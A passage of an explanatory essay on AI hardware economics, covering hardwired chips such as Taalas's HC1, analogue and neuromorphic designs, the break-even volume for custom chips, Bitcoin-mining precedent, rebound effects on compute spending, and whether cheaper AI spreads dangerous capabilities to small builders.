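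The startup Etched announced its Sohu chip in 2024 and claimed that a server with eight of them would generate over 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. By the 2 × N rule, each chip would have to do about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, more than four times the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. Sohu keeps its weights in ordinary memory, so its owner can load a new transformer without buying a new chip. A single user would still have to wait for the chip to read the weights for every token.

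### Taalas's HC1

Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, removed that wait by building the weights into the circuits. Its first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. TSMC makes the chip on a 6 nm process. At 815 mm², it's close to the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one piece. It has 53 billion transistors, or fewer than seven per parameter, including those that do the arithmetic. SRAM would need 24 transistors just to store one 4-bit weight.

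The company's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, says that the HC1 generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user, costs a twentieth as much to build as competing hardware and uses a tenth of the power. heise online lists these speeds for the same model:

| Hardware | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 230 |
| Groq | 609 |
| SambaNova | 916 |
| Cerebras | 1,936 |
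| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 |

The HC1 figure comes from Taalas itself, but people who tried its public demo got close to it. Heise online measured almost 16,000 tokens a second, and CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions.

Nearly all of the speed comes from not having to read the weights from memory. At 16 bits per parameter, reading them 17,000 times a second would take 272 times the memory bandwidth of the gaming card in the earlier example. The arithmetic needs 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, only about three times what that card can do.

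The HC1's advantage is smaller when a GPU serves many users. *Taalas HC1* puts the chip's cost at about 0.75 cents per million tokens, a thirteenth of what Cerebras was charging. An H100 that costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its 16-bit speed would produce a million tokens for about 2.2 cents, ignoring the memory reads for each user's own text. On these rough numbers, the HC1 is 74 times as fast as an H200 for one user but only about three times as cheap per token as a busy H100.

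The HC1 also gives worse answers than the original model, because Taalas compressed the weights to 3 and 6 bits. Bajic acknowledges this and says the next generation, HC2, will use a standard 4-bit format.

Long texts are a harder problem because the chip keeps its record of the text so far in SRAM. For this model, the record takes about 131 KB per token at 16 bits, so a full 128,000-token text would need 17 GB. Storing that would take about 800 billion transistors, 15 times as many as the chip has. Taalas measured the chip's speed with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

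A new model requires a new chip. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 patterned layers change from one model to the next. Taalas says the change takes about two months. Even so, Llama 3.1, the model built into the HC1, was already a year and a half old when the company announced the chip.

Customers can adjust the model with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that the chip keeps in rewritable memory. They can't use the chip to train a model from scratch, and it couldn't run the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, which would keep changing its own weights as it worked.

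On August 6, 2026, AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, said it had agreed to buy Taalas for an undisclosed price. SiliconANGLE reports that AMD wants to use Taalas's chips alongside its GPUs in the same racks. Nvidia had agreed in December 2025 to license technology from Groq, another maker of inference chips, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Both companies evidently think specialised chips are useful for inference, but neither is replacing its GPUs with them.

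### How many chips a model needs

When the weights are part of the circuits, the amount of silicon grows in proportion to the number of parameters:

number of chips = N / (parameters per chip), rounded up

The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters, and SiliconANGLE reports that HC2 is meant for models of about 20 billion. The table assumes that larger models can be split evenly among chips:

| Model | Parameters | Chips at 8 billion each | Chips at 20 billion each |
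|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 84 | 34 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 125 | 50 |
| Frontier model, by Patel's estimate | 5 trillion | 625 | 250 |

HRM-Text would need an eighth of an HC1, or about 100 mm², roughly the area of the main chip in a phone. If a theory of intelligence let a model with 100 billion parameters perform as well as one with a trillion, the number of HC1-sized chips needed would fall from 125 to 13.

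Only some algorithmic insights reduce the silicon a hardwired chip needs. A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic per token, but the chip still needs circuits for every parameter. In a hardwired DeepSeek-V3, about 94% of those circuits would do nothing useful for any given token. Ant Group's mixture of experts would fill three HC1-sized chips, while the dense model it matched would fit on one. Tiny recursive models apply the same few layers repeatedly, which takes time but no extra silicon.

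Taalas has simulated a multi-chip version of DeepSeek-R1, which has the same number of parameters as DeepSeek-V3. *Taalas HC1* reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens a second per user at 7.6 cents per million tokens, ten times the cost of the 8-billion-parameter model. If a real system matched the simulation, people could run a large reasoning model almost as fast as the small one, but they would still depend on an operator who owned dozens of chips.

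### Brain-inspired and analogue chips

Several experimental chips copy the way the brain combines memory and calculation. IBM's NorthPole has 256 cores, each with its own memory, and doesn't use separate memory chips while it runs. In 2023 Dharmendra Modha and colleagues reported that it classified images using a 25th of the energy of a GPU made on a similar process. A year later IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 NorthPole chips in less than a millisecond per token. That is about 190 million parameters per chip, compared with the HC1's 8 billion, but NorthPole can load a new model without changing the hardware.

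Intel's Loihi 2 chip communicates in spikes, so parts of the chip that aren't sending any use little energy. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues used it to run a 370-million-parameter language model that avoids matrix multiplication. In their preliminary results, the model generated up to three times as many tokens a second as transformers on a small GPU and used half the energy. Part of the gain may come from the model rather than the chip.

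Analogue chips let physics do the arithmetic. Each weight is the conductance G of a tiny device, meaning how easily current flows through it. When the chip applies a voltage V, the current through the device is G × V, and the currents from many devices add up where their wires join:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

That sum is most of what a neural network computes, and the weights never move. But the devices are noisy, and converting the result back into digital numbers takes energy.

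Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM reported in 2023 that their analogue chip did up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, not far above the 9 trillion that Dally gives for the digital H100. They made the chip on an older 14 nm process, which puts it at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. It came close to the accuracy of ordinary software on a speech recognition test, but the model had 45 million weights and needed five chips. At the same density, a model with 8 billion weights would need almost 900.

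### Diminishing returns

Once designers have removed most of the waste, further gains have to come from somewhere else. Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff studied this in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019). They used the datasheets of thousands of chips to estimate how much faster a chip would get from better transistors alone, and then calculated

gain from design = total gain / gain from transistors

Their clearest case is Bitcoin mining, in which chips repeat one fixed calculation. The speed of mining chips per unit of area had risen several hundredfold since the first specialised ones, but better design accounted for only about a factor of 2. Nearly all the rest came from better transistors, and transistors are now improving more slowly.

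This limits the gains after the first specialised chip. The move from GPUs to mining chips was a big improvement, and so is the move from an H200 to an HC1 for a single user. But the HC1 already has its weights in its circuits, so much of any further gain depends on denser transistors, fewer bits or smaller models. Unlike Bitcoin's calculation, AI algorithms also change. Each new algorithm gives designers something new to optimise, but may make their previous chips obsolete.

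### Hooker's hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they're better. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had the basic methods by the 1980s, but the networks did badly for decades on processors that did only a few operations at a time. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. The next year, a Stanford group trained a network of similar size on three machines with GPUs, chips designed for video games.

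If Hooker is right, an idea's failure on today's chips is weak evidence against it. In *All in on MatMul?*, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025) make the related argument that AI hardware and research depend so heavily on matrix multiplication that the field risks an "innovation monoculture."

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in its matrix circuits but only around 6.7 × 10¹³ in its general-purpose ones. A new algorithm that couldn't use the matrix circuits would run at about a fifteenth of the speed, and memory problems could slow it further. Someone comparing it with a transformer on the same GPU might wrongly conclude that the algorithm was a bad idea.

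The 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s that Byrnes uses in his argument is the speed of an RTX 4090's general-purpose circuits, so he doesn't assume that a brain-like algorithm would suit its matrix circuits. He does assume that the algorithm could keep the general-purpose circuits busy. If it kept jumping between scattered places in memory, it could run far below that speed until somebody designed a better chip.

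Designing that chip may also require changing the algorithm. In *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, Dally, Turakhia and Han describe a chip called Darwin that assembles long DNA sequences up to 15,000 times as fast as a CPU. They also write that most applications need to be modified to run much faster on specialised hardware. Someone who discovered a theory of intelligence would therefore probably need chip designers to get its full benefit, though not to show that it worked.

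### Faster matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting each large matrix into four blocks and applying his method recursively reduces the total to about n^2.81.

In October and November 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Many researchers had expected 2, and the best previous methods had reached about 2.37 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

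This looks like an enormous saving for AI. Llama 3.1 8B contains matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, and for n = 4,096, n³ is 512 times as large as n^2.25. But the exponent describes only how the cost grows. The actual cost is K × n^2.25 for some constant K, and this is less than n³ only when

n > K^(4/3)

If K were a trillion, n would have to exceed 10¹⁶, and each matrix would have at least 10³² entries. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to 9/4, but Pass calls it "galactic" because its constants are "enormous." Maier also writes that the result would not change practical computing.

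Even Strassen's method is difficult to use on real chips. It replaces one multiplication in eight with extra additions, and the chip has to store the intermediate results. Moving them to and from memory often takes more time than the method saves. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a lot of engineering, methods of this kind ran about 8 to 18% faster than the standard software, with similar gains when models such as DeepSeek-R1 were reading a prompt. That is useful in a large data center, but it came 57 years after Strassen published his method and is far short of a factor of 512.

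These methods don't help when a model generates text for one person. The chip then multiplies each matrix by a single column of numbers, so it uses each weight once and has no repeated work to avoid. The gaming card in the earlier example would still produce at most 62 tokens a second.

An experiment at ETH Zurich shows that a calculation can take less time even when it requires more operations. GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026) describes a way to multiply matrices of 64-bit numbers on Nvidia's B300, a chip with far more circuitry for 4-bit numbers than for 64-bit ones. The method represents large numbers by their remainders. For example, 23 is the only whole number below 105 that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. The chip can therefore do the arithmetic on small remainders and rebuild the large number at the end. The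 method does dozens of multiplications for each one it replaces, but it is up to 83 times as fast as the chip's native 64-bit arithmetic.

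## When a specialised chip is cheaper than a general-purpose one

A specialised chip can use less energy than a GPU and still be more expensive once the upfront cost of designing it is included. Nvidia spreads its design costs over millions of GPUs. A company that designs a chip for one algorithm has to recover its costs from fewer chips, and before a better algorithm comes along.

### What a chip costs

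A factory builds a chip's circuits in layers by shining light through patterned plates, called masks, onto a wafer. Every design needs its own set of masks, and a set costs more for newer manufacturing processes, which are labelled with smaller numbers of nanometres (nm). In late 2016, a set cost $65,000 at 250 nm, $2.25 million at 28 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm, according to *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). Prices fall as a process ages. *The Economics of ASICs*, published by Electronic Design, puts a 28 nm set at about $1.5 million in 2018, half its price when the process was new.

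Masks are only part of the one-off cost. For a neural-network chip, Khazraee and colleagues estimated a total of $4.3 million at 28 nm and $8.6 million at 16 nm. Most of the money not spent on masks goes to engineers, design software and licences for ready-made circuits. The layout software alone cost $20,000 a month, more than the engineer who used it.

Companies rarely publish what a leading AI chip costs to design. Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* uses a figure of $500 million, but this is a round number from a weak source. As a rough check, Taalas had raised $219 million in total when AMD agreed to buy it (권, 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*), so its HC1 chip, made on an older 6 nm process, probably cost less than that to design.

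The factory then charges for each wafer. It cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and some of them don't work:

cost per good die = wafer price / (dies per wafer × share that work)

Nvidia's B200, a data-center GPU, contains two dies of about 800 mm² each. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the dies work. A wafer has room for roughly 64 dies of this size, so about 39 work and each working die costs around $440. For comparison, a 28 nm wafer cost $7,600 in 2016.

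The dies turn out to be a small part of the bill. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives this breakdown:

| Part of a B200 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two logic dies | $900 |
| 192 GB of fast memory | $2,900 |
| Packaging, which joins the dies and memory | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | $1,000 |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 |
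| Total | about $6,400 |

Nvidia reportedly sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000, at a gross margin of about 80%. That margin has to cover Nvidia's research and software.

Google pays a smaller markup on its TPUs. It designs their overall structure, and the chip company Broadcom does the detailed design and orders the chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that each seventh-generation TPU costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for it. Amazon, which owns a chip-design company, pays about $4,000 for each Trainium2.

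According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the seventh-generation TPU does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100. Nvidia's B200 does about as many as the TPU and costs about as much to make, so Google saves money with TPUs mostly by avoiding Nvidia's margin, and much less by removing the GPU's extra circuitry.

### The break-even volume

Let F be the one-off design cost, s the cost of each specialised chip, and g the cost of the general-purpose chips that would do the same work. Each specialised chip saves its owner g − s, so N chips save N × (g − s). The design has paid for itself when this equals F:

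N = F / (g − s)

If the fixed cost F is $500 million, a B200 costs g = $35,000 and a TPU costs s = $12,000, the saving is $23,000 a chip and the break-even volume is about 22,000 chips. That is a small order for a large company. Amazon, for example, had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. A university that needed 1,000 chips would save only $23 million, far less than the $500 million fixed cost.

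Multiplying both sides by g gives the amount the owner would otherwise have spent on GPUs:

N × g = F / (1 − s/g)

A specialised chip that halves the cost of a computation recovers its one-off design cost only if the owner would otherwise have spent at least twice that amount on the computation. *ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016) gives the rule of thumb that a specialised chip is likely to save money if a year of the computation costs at least twice the design cost and the chip at least halves the cost of each operation. When the computation costs ten times the design cost, a chip that is only 1.11 times as cost-effective is enough to break even.

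Whether a specialised chip is cheaper depends heavily on Nvidia's prices, which can fall without any change in technology. If Nvidia charged $15,000 for a B200, still more than twice what it costs to make, the saving would shrink to $3,000 and the break-even volume would rise to 167,000 chips. At $12,000, no volume would be enough to break even.

The calculation so far also assumes that both chips last equally long. Suppose a GPU would be useful for five years, but a new algorithm makes the specialised chip obsolete after L years. Each specialised chip then replaces only L/5 of a GPU's working life:

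N = F / (g × L/5 − s)

| Useful life of the specialised chip | Saving per chip | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $23,000 | 22,000 |
| 4 years | $16,000 | 31,000 |
| 3 years | $9,000 | 56,000 |
| 2 years | $2,000 | 250,000 |
| 1.5 years | none | never |

A specialised chip is cheaper than a general-purpose one if it stays useful for more than about 1.7 years. A company that paid only the production cost of around $5,000 could accept a life as short as nine months, though it would have to pay for a new design each time. Taalas tries to lower the design cost by changing only two layers of its chip for each new model.

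A long design time also raises the break-even volume. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala found that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the same work costs less than half as much after two years. If a chip takes two years to design and doesn't improve on the original plan, g falls from $35,000 to about $15,800 before the first chip arrives, and the break-even volume rises to about 130,000. *Extreme Datacenter Specialization* (2018) notes that expensive masks and long lead times prevent designers from making quick, gradual changes to a design.

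### What a settled theory would change

A specialised chip is cheaper when demand is large and the algorithm stays the same for years. A theory of intelligence could help keep the algorithm stable. If researchers agreed on how a mind should learn and reason, a designer could build those operations into circuits with less fear that next year's method would need different ones.

Rapid algorithmic progress favours general-purpose chips, because their owners can reprogram them to use new methods instead of buying new hardware. A chip with a fixed procedure can use only the improvements its designers allowed for. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared ways of running DeepSeek-R1 on the same type of GPU, Nvidia's B300. The basic software produced about 1,000 tokens a second. Spreading the model's experts over many chips, and using separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers, raised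 this to about 8,000, and predicting several tokens at a time raised it to about 14,000.

The algorithm might keep changing after the theory is complete, though. AIXI, for example, is a fixed definition of intelligence that leaves open nearly every question about how to compute anything quickly. Byrnes expects researchers to spend a few years making the brain's algorithm efficient after they understand it. Those years would be a bad time to commit to a specialised chip.

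A designer can specialise a chip without a complete theory, as long as the operations built into it stay the same. Google was using its first TPU in 2015, two years before the transformer appeared, and later TPUs run transformers well because both transformers and the networks before them consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Designers can build the stable operations into the hardware and leave the rest programmable, which gives up some efficiency but keeps the chip useful for longer.

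Demand creates a stranger problem for the hope of running AI on a few special chips. HRM-Text, the 1-billion-parameter model, would need about 100 mm² of hardwired silicon. If 60% of 800 mm² dies work and defects are scattered randomly, about 94% of 100 mm² dies should work, because each has an eighth of the area in which a defect could land. A wafer would then yield around 600 good dies. Even at $17,000 a wafer, each would cost about $28, before packaging and testing. Adding a $500 million design cost changes the picture:

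| Chips made | Silicon plus share of design cost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about $500,000 |
| 1 million | about $530 |
| 100 million | about $33 |

An RTX 4090 cost $1,599 at launch. If one card could do the work of one specialised chip, the break-even volume would be about 320,000 chips. Even if a new theory let each user get by with a single chip, the specialised chip would be cheaper only if hundreds of thousands of people wanted the same one. Byrnes's small group in a basement would therefore buy gaming GPUs, though its successors might buy the $33 chip if demand grew large enough.

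An older process would lower these volumes, because designing the chip would cost millions instead of hundreds of millions. The chip would be larger and use more energy, but that might not matter for a model small enough to fit on it.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for an important algorithm that stopped changing. Miners add a trial number to a block of transactions and put the result through a scrambling function called a hash. They try new numbers until the output starts with enough zeros, and the first to succeed gets new bitcoins. Bitcoin's rules specify the function, so chip designers knew what miners would be computing for years to come.

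Bitcoin miners started with CPUs in 2009, moved on to GPUs, and then tried FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. The first mining ASIC came back from the factory in late December 2012. Its designers used a cheap, old 130 nm process, and others followed at 110 and 65 nm. Some firms paid for their designs by taking advance orders or selling shares. Once these chips had shown there was a market, companies with more money moved to 28 nm in 2013 and later to 16 nm. Magaki and colleagues counted more than 27 designs in about three years.

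Khazraee and colleagues also calculated the gain from specialisation. For each billion hashes a second, hardware, electricity and the building came to $3,404 with a GPU and $3.22 with a 28 nm ASIC server they designed, a 1,057-fold difference. They assumed that the ASIC would last 1.5 years and the GPU three, so the gap per year of use is probably about half as large, or roughly 500-fold. They found that even a 250 nm chip, with a one-off cost of only $561,000, would beat a GPU by a factor of about 12.

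Cheaper hashing didn't reduce spending on mining hardware. The first Bitcoin network did 7.15 million hashes a second, about a twentieth of what one two-CPU server in the comparison can do. By November 2015 the network was 50 billion to 80 billion times as fast, depending on which of the paper's two figures is used. At the 28 nm server's cost of $1.08 per billion hashes a second, replacing the whole network would have cost about $620 million. Magaki and colleagues write that miners' capital spending rose with Bitcoin's value. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Data centers used for bitcoin mining* describes very strong growth in mining and its energy use from 2014 to 2018.

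Taylor (2017) describes how mining had largely moved from people's homes into corporate data centers, even though chips were cheap. One company might design the chips, own the building and run the machines.

Bitcoin mining differs from AI computation in ways that limit the analogy. Bitcoin pays out a set number of coins however fast miners compute, so each miner has to keep up with the others to keep its share. More AI computation can produce more useful work, though how much of that work people want is a separate question. Bitcoin's users also agreed to one algorithm, whereas AI competitors could still try a better algorithm even if someone had a theory of intelligence.

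Hashing is also unusually easy to put on a chip because it needs almost no memory or communication between chips. In the same calculations, specialisation produced only a 155-fold gain for Litecoin, a similar currency whose hash function relies on memory. The gain for neural networks was 199-fold, but the comparison used an Nvidia K20X, which lacks the matrix circuits that give today's GPUs much of the same gain.

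### Custom chips in 2026

Big technology companies are now buying specialised chips in large numbers. JPMorgan expects custom chips to make up 41% of AI accelerators shipped in 2026 and 54% in 2027, as 李 (2026) reports in *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU，博通TPU“供应链隐身”不代表订单存疑*. The research firm Omdia expects custom chips to overtake GPUs a year later, with 10.5 million custom chips and about 10.1 million GPUs shipped in 2028, according to IT之家's *Omdia：2028年AI-ASIC出货量超GPU* (2026).

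Chip counts overstate the importance of custom chips, which make up a smaller share of spending than of units. At $4,000 each, Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips cost about $5.6 billion, while Nvidia's revenue from AI computing was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025 alone. A Trainium2 also does only about two-thirds as many operations a second as an H100.

Google has gone furthest with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that it held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Google has also started selling them. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes its finance chief as saying that TPU systems first went to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026. Morgan Stanley expects $84 billion of such sales in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.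 Selling to outside customers spreads the design cost over more chips, but those customers also pay Google a margin, so s is higher for them.

Broadcom and Marvell have about 90% of the market for designing custom chips, which JPMorgan estimates at $60 billion to $70 billion in 2026. Nearly all of this is for programmable chips like TPUs and Trainium. It's evidence that companies with huge, steady demand can save money by designing such chips themselves, but it's weak evidence about chips built for a single algorithm.

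GPU makers are also adding more specialised designs. Nvidia has released a chip just for inference since its reported $20 billion deal with Groq, which 권 describes as a purchase of assets. Besides buying Taalas, AMD agreed in July 2026 to build Cerebras's chips into its systems.

Even so, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can adapt to new models. She said in July that no single kind of chip suits everything. AMD sells GPUs, so she has an interest in her forecast being right, but her reason is consistent with the break-even formula. Her forecast is also compatible with JPMorgan's if she means share of spending, since GPUs cost much more per chip.

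### Scarce memory and factory space

A specialised chip still needs a factory to make it, and it usually needs memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that advanced wafers, packaging and fast memory have all been in short supply since 2023. TSMC makes the great majority of the most advanced chips, so a company that designs its own AI chip to avoid Nvidia may still have to wait for the same production lines.

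Memory is the largest expense for custom chips as well as GPUs. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025 across the main AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. JPMorgan expects average prices for ordinary memory to rise by about 250% in 2026. The fast memory in AI chips sells under separate contracts, and its price may not follow. If it did, the memory in a B200 would go from $2,900 to about $10,000. A TPU has the same amount of memory, so if sellers passed on the increase without adding a margin, g and s would both rise by about $7,000. The break-even volume would therefore stay at 22,000, but the specialised chip would cost $19,000 instead of $12,000.

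Building the weights into the circuits avoids most of this memory but uses far more silicon. DeepSeek-V3 would need 84 chips the size of Taalas's HC1. Four B200s, which contain eight dies of about that size, have enough memory for the model at one byte per parameter. The hardwired version would answer a single user much faster but would need about ten times as many dies. Taalas can at least use a 6 nm process, where it doesn't compete directly with the newest GPUs for factory capacity.

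Making chips in older factories doesn't solve the problem for large models. Khazraee and colleagues' 28 nm neural-network chip did 7.3 trillion operations a second and cost about $97, including its share of the server. In 2016 the same work would have taken 28 K20X GPUs, at a total cost of $93,000. Today it takes less than 1% of an H100, or about $184 of a $25,000 GPU. The old chip costs $87 less up front, but it draws about 50 watts more than that fraction of an H100. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs around $36 a year, which cancels the saving in less than two and a half years. A newer 28 nm design with low-precision arithmetic would do better, and a very small model might not need much arithmetic.

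## What cheaper AI would do to hardware spending and to control over AI

A theory of intelligence might let capable AI run on very little hardware, but people might still use a lot of it. When something gets cheaper, people sometimes buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. Economists call this a rebound effect. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

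### How a cheaper task can raise the total bill

Total spending is the price of a task multiplied by the number of tasks. Suppose customers pay $1 each to have an AI check 1 million contracts a year. A better algorithm does the job with a tenth of the compute, and the price falls to 10 cents. If customers still want 1 million checks, they spend $100,000, and nine-tenths of the chips are idle. At 10 million checks, they spend $1 million again and all the chips are busy. At 30 million, they spend $3 million, and AI providers have to triple their number of chips.

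Few firms have 30 times as many contracts to check, but at 10 cents they might check every draft and every email too. If the number of tasks is proportional to price^(−e), where e measures how strongly buyers respond to price, a tenfold price cut multiplies spending by 10^(e − 1). Spending roughly triples if e is 1.5 and falls by two-thirds if e is 0.5.

If the saving comes from cheaper chips instead of a better algorithm, each check still takes as much calculation as before. Running the 30 million checks then takes 30 times as many chips of the same speed, though spending stays at $3 million. Electricity use also rises 30-fold unless the new chips use less power.

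### Prices and spending since 2021

The price of running AI has fallen very fast. Advisor Perspectives' *Artificial Intelligence Content Hub* cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that a constant level of performance got about ten times cheaper every year from 2021 to 2024, or 1,000 times cheaper in all. The hub puts the more recent rate at five to ten times a year, based on research at MIT. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices of running benchmarks and also found that they fell remarkably fast.

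Hardware spending has risen over the same years. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. That is also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered late.

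These numbers are consistent with a strong rebound but don't prove one. The totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and companies buy hardware for the demand they expect in later years. Better models would also have attracted customers even if prices hadn't fallen. Many customers move to better models instead of staying at a fixed level of performance, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*, reported in July that business users were facing enormous AI bills at the same time.

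The same pattern holds for training. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold, so each year a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much training compute as the year before. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 a year, the cost of reproducing an old model would have fallen by about three-quarters each year. The leading companies used the savings to train better models and also increased their budgets.

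Even if human-level AI ran on one gaming GPU, the owners of big data centers would still have plenty of use for them, because employers might want many copies. A $1,599 card that lasts three years and draws 450 watts costs about 10 cents an hour, including electricity at the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour used in Epoch AI's data-center model. At that price, an employer who would otherwise hire one engineer might want a hundred AI engineers. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that by the time such AI exists, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies.

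A sudden improvement could still leave chips idle for a while. If an algorithm cut the compute for each task by a factor of 1,000, people would have to find 1,000 times as many tasks to keep the same chips busy. That might take years, because many tasks also need factories, permits or a person to read the result. Chip prices would probably fall in the meantime, including for small builders. Bitcoin miners, however, kept spending more on hardware as hashing got cheaper.

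### Wider access and a longer reach for the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, so people who already spend a lot can go further. In their model,

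performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts dollars into compute and f_a converts compute into performance. Better chips improve f_h, better algorithms improve f_a, and either improvement produces both effects.

GPT-3, for example, cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. OpenAI still increased its spending, reportedly to as much as $100 million for GPT-4, which could do much more than GPT-3.

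Suppose some new ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year. A large company that can afford 10²⁶ FLOP can train it after one year. A smaller company with 10²⁴ FLOP needs about five years, and a person who can run one gaming GPU for a year needs between 10 and 11. By then the large company still has about 38,000 times as much compute as that person, and can do things that neither could do at the start.

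This example assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone learns of new algorithms at the same time. Both assumptions favor the small builder, because the largest companies have increased their budgets fastest and keep many of their methods secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Algorithms that help most at large scale would widen the gap further.

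Small builders can catch up where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth almost nothing. But in stock trading or a lawsuit, even a slight advantage over an opponent can be worth a lot. Small builders can also avoid the cost of training when a large company publishes its model's parameters. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes how models with under 30 billion parameters are becoming more capable and easier to run on cheap hardware, for people with good or bad intentions.

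Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities, such as help with designing biological weapons, to appear first in the largest companies' models and then spread. Those companies would therefore have some time to warn governments and build defenses. For example, software companies could use the best model to find and fix security holes before weaker models could exploit them.

There are exceptions. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which a gaming GPU could do in two weeks. A similarly small program might help someone design a pathogen.

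### Byrnes's reply about careless users

Byrnes had answered a version of this argument earlier that year, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. In that version, what AI can do on a gaming PC doesn't matter much, because responsible organizations with big clusters will always have something smarter. Byrnes thinks the absolute level of ability matters most. If an AI on one PC can work out how to make and release a new pandemic virus, it can do so whether or not a company elsewhere has a better AI.

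The company's AI would help only if people used it to protect everyone else, and Byrnes doubts that they would. They might not try, they might fail to coordinate, or defense might be much harder than attack. He compares this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and which people had failed to ban when he wrote. In his view, most smart people and powerful institutions weren't working on the problem, a few were trying and failing, and a few were making it worse.

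The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Pilz and colleagues accept that some technologies favor the attacker, and that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker one. In such cases they want governments to respond early and perhaps restrict the spread of the ability. The two sides still disagree about how long defenders would have. In the example above, the smaller company was four years behind the large one. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to go from unimpressive to superintelligent in at most two years, which would leave little time to build defenses.

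His argument is strongest for biology, where one successful attack can kill many people and a vaccine takes time to make and distribute. It's weaker for computer security, where a software company can send a fix to millions of machines within hours.

### Finding and counting chips

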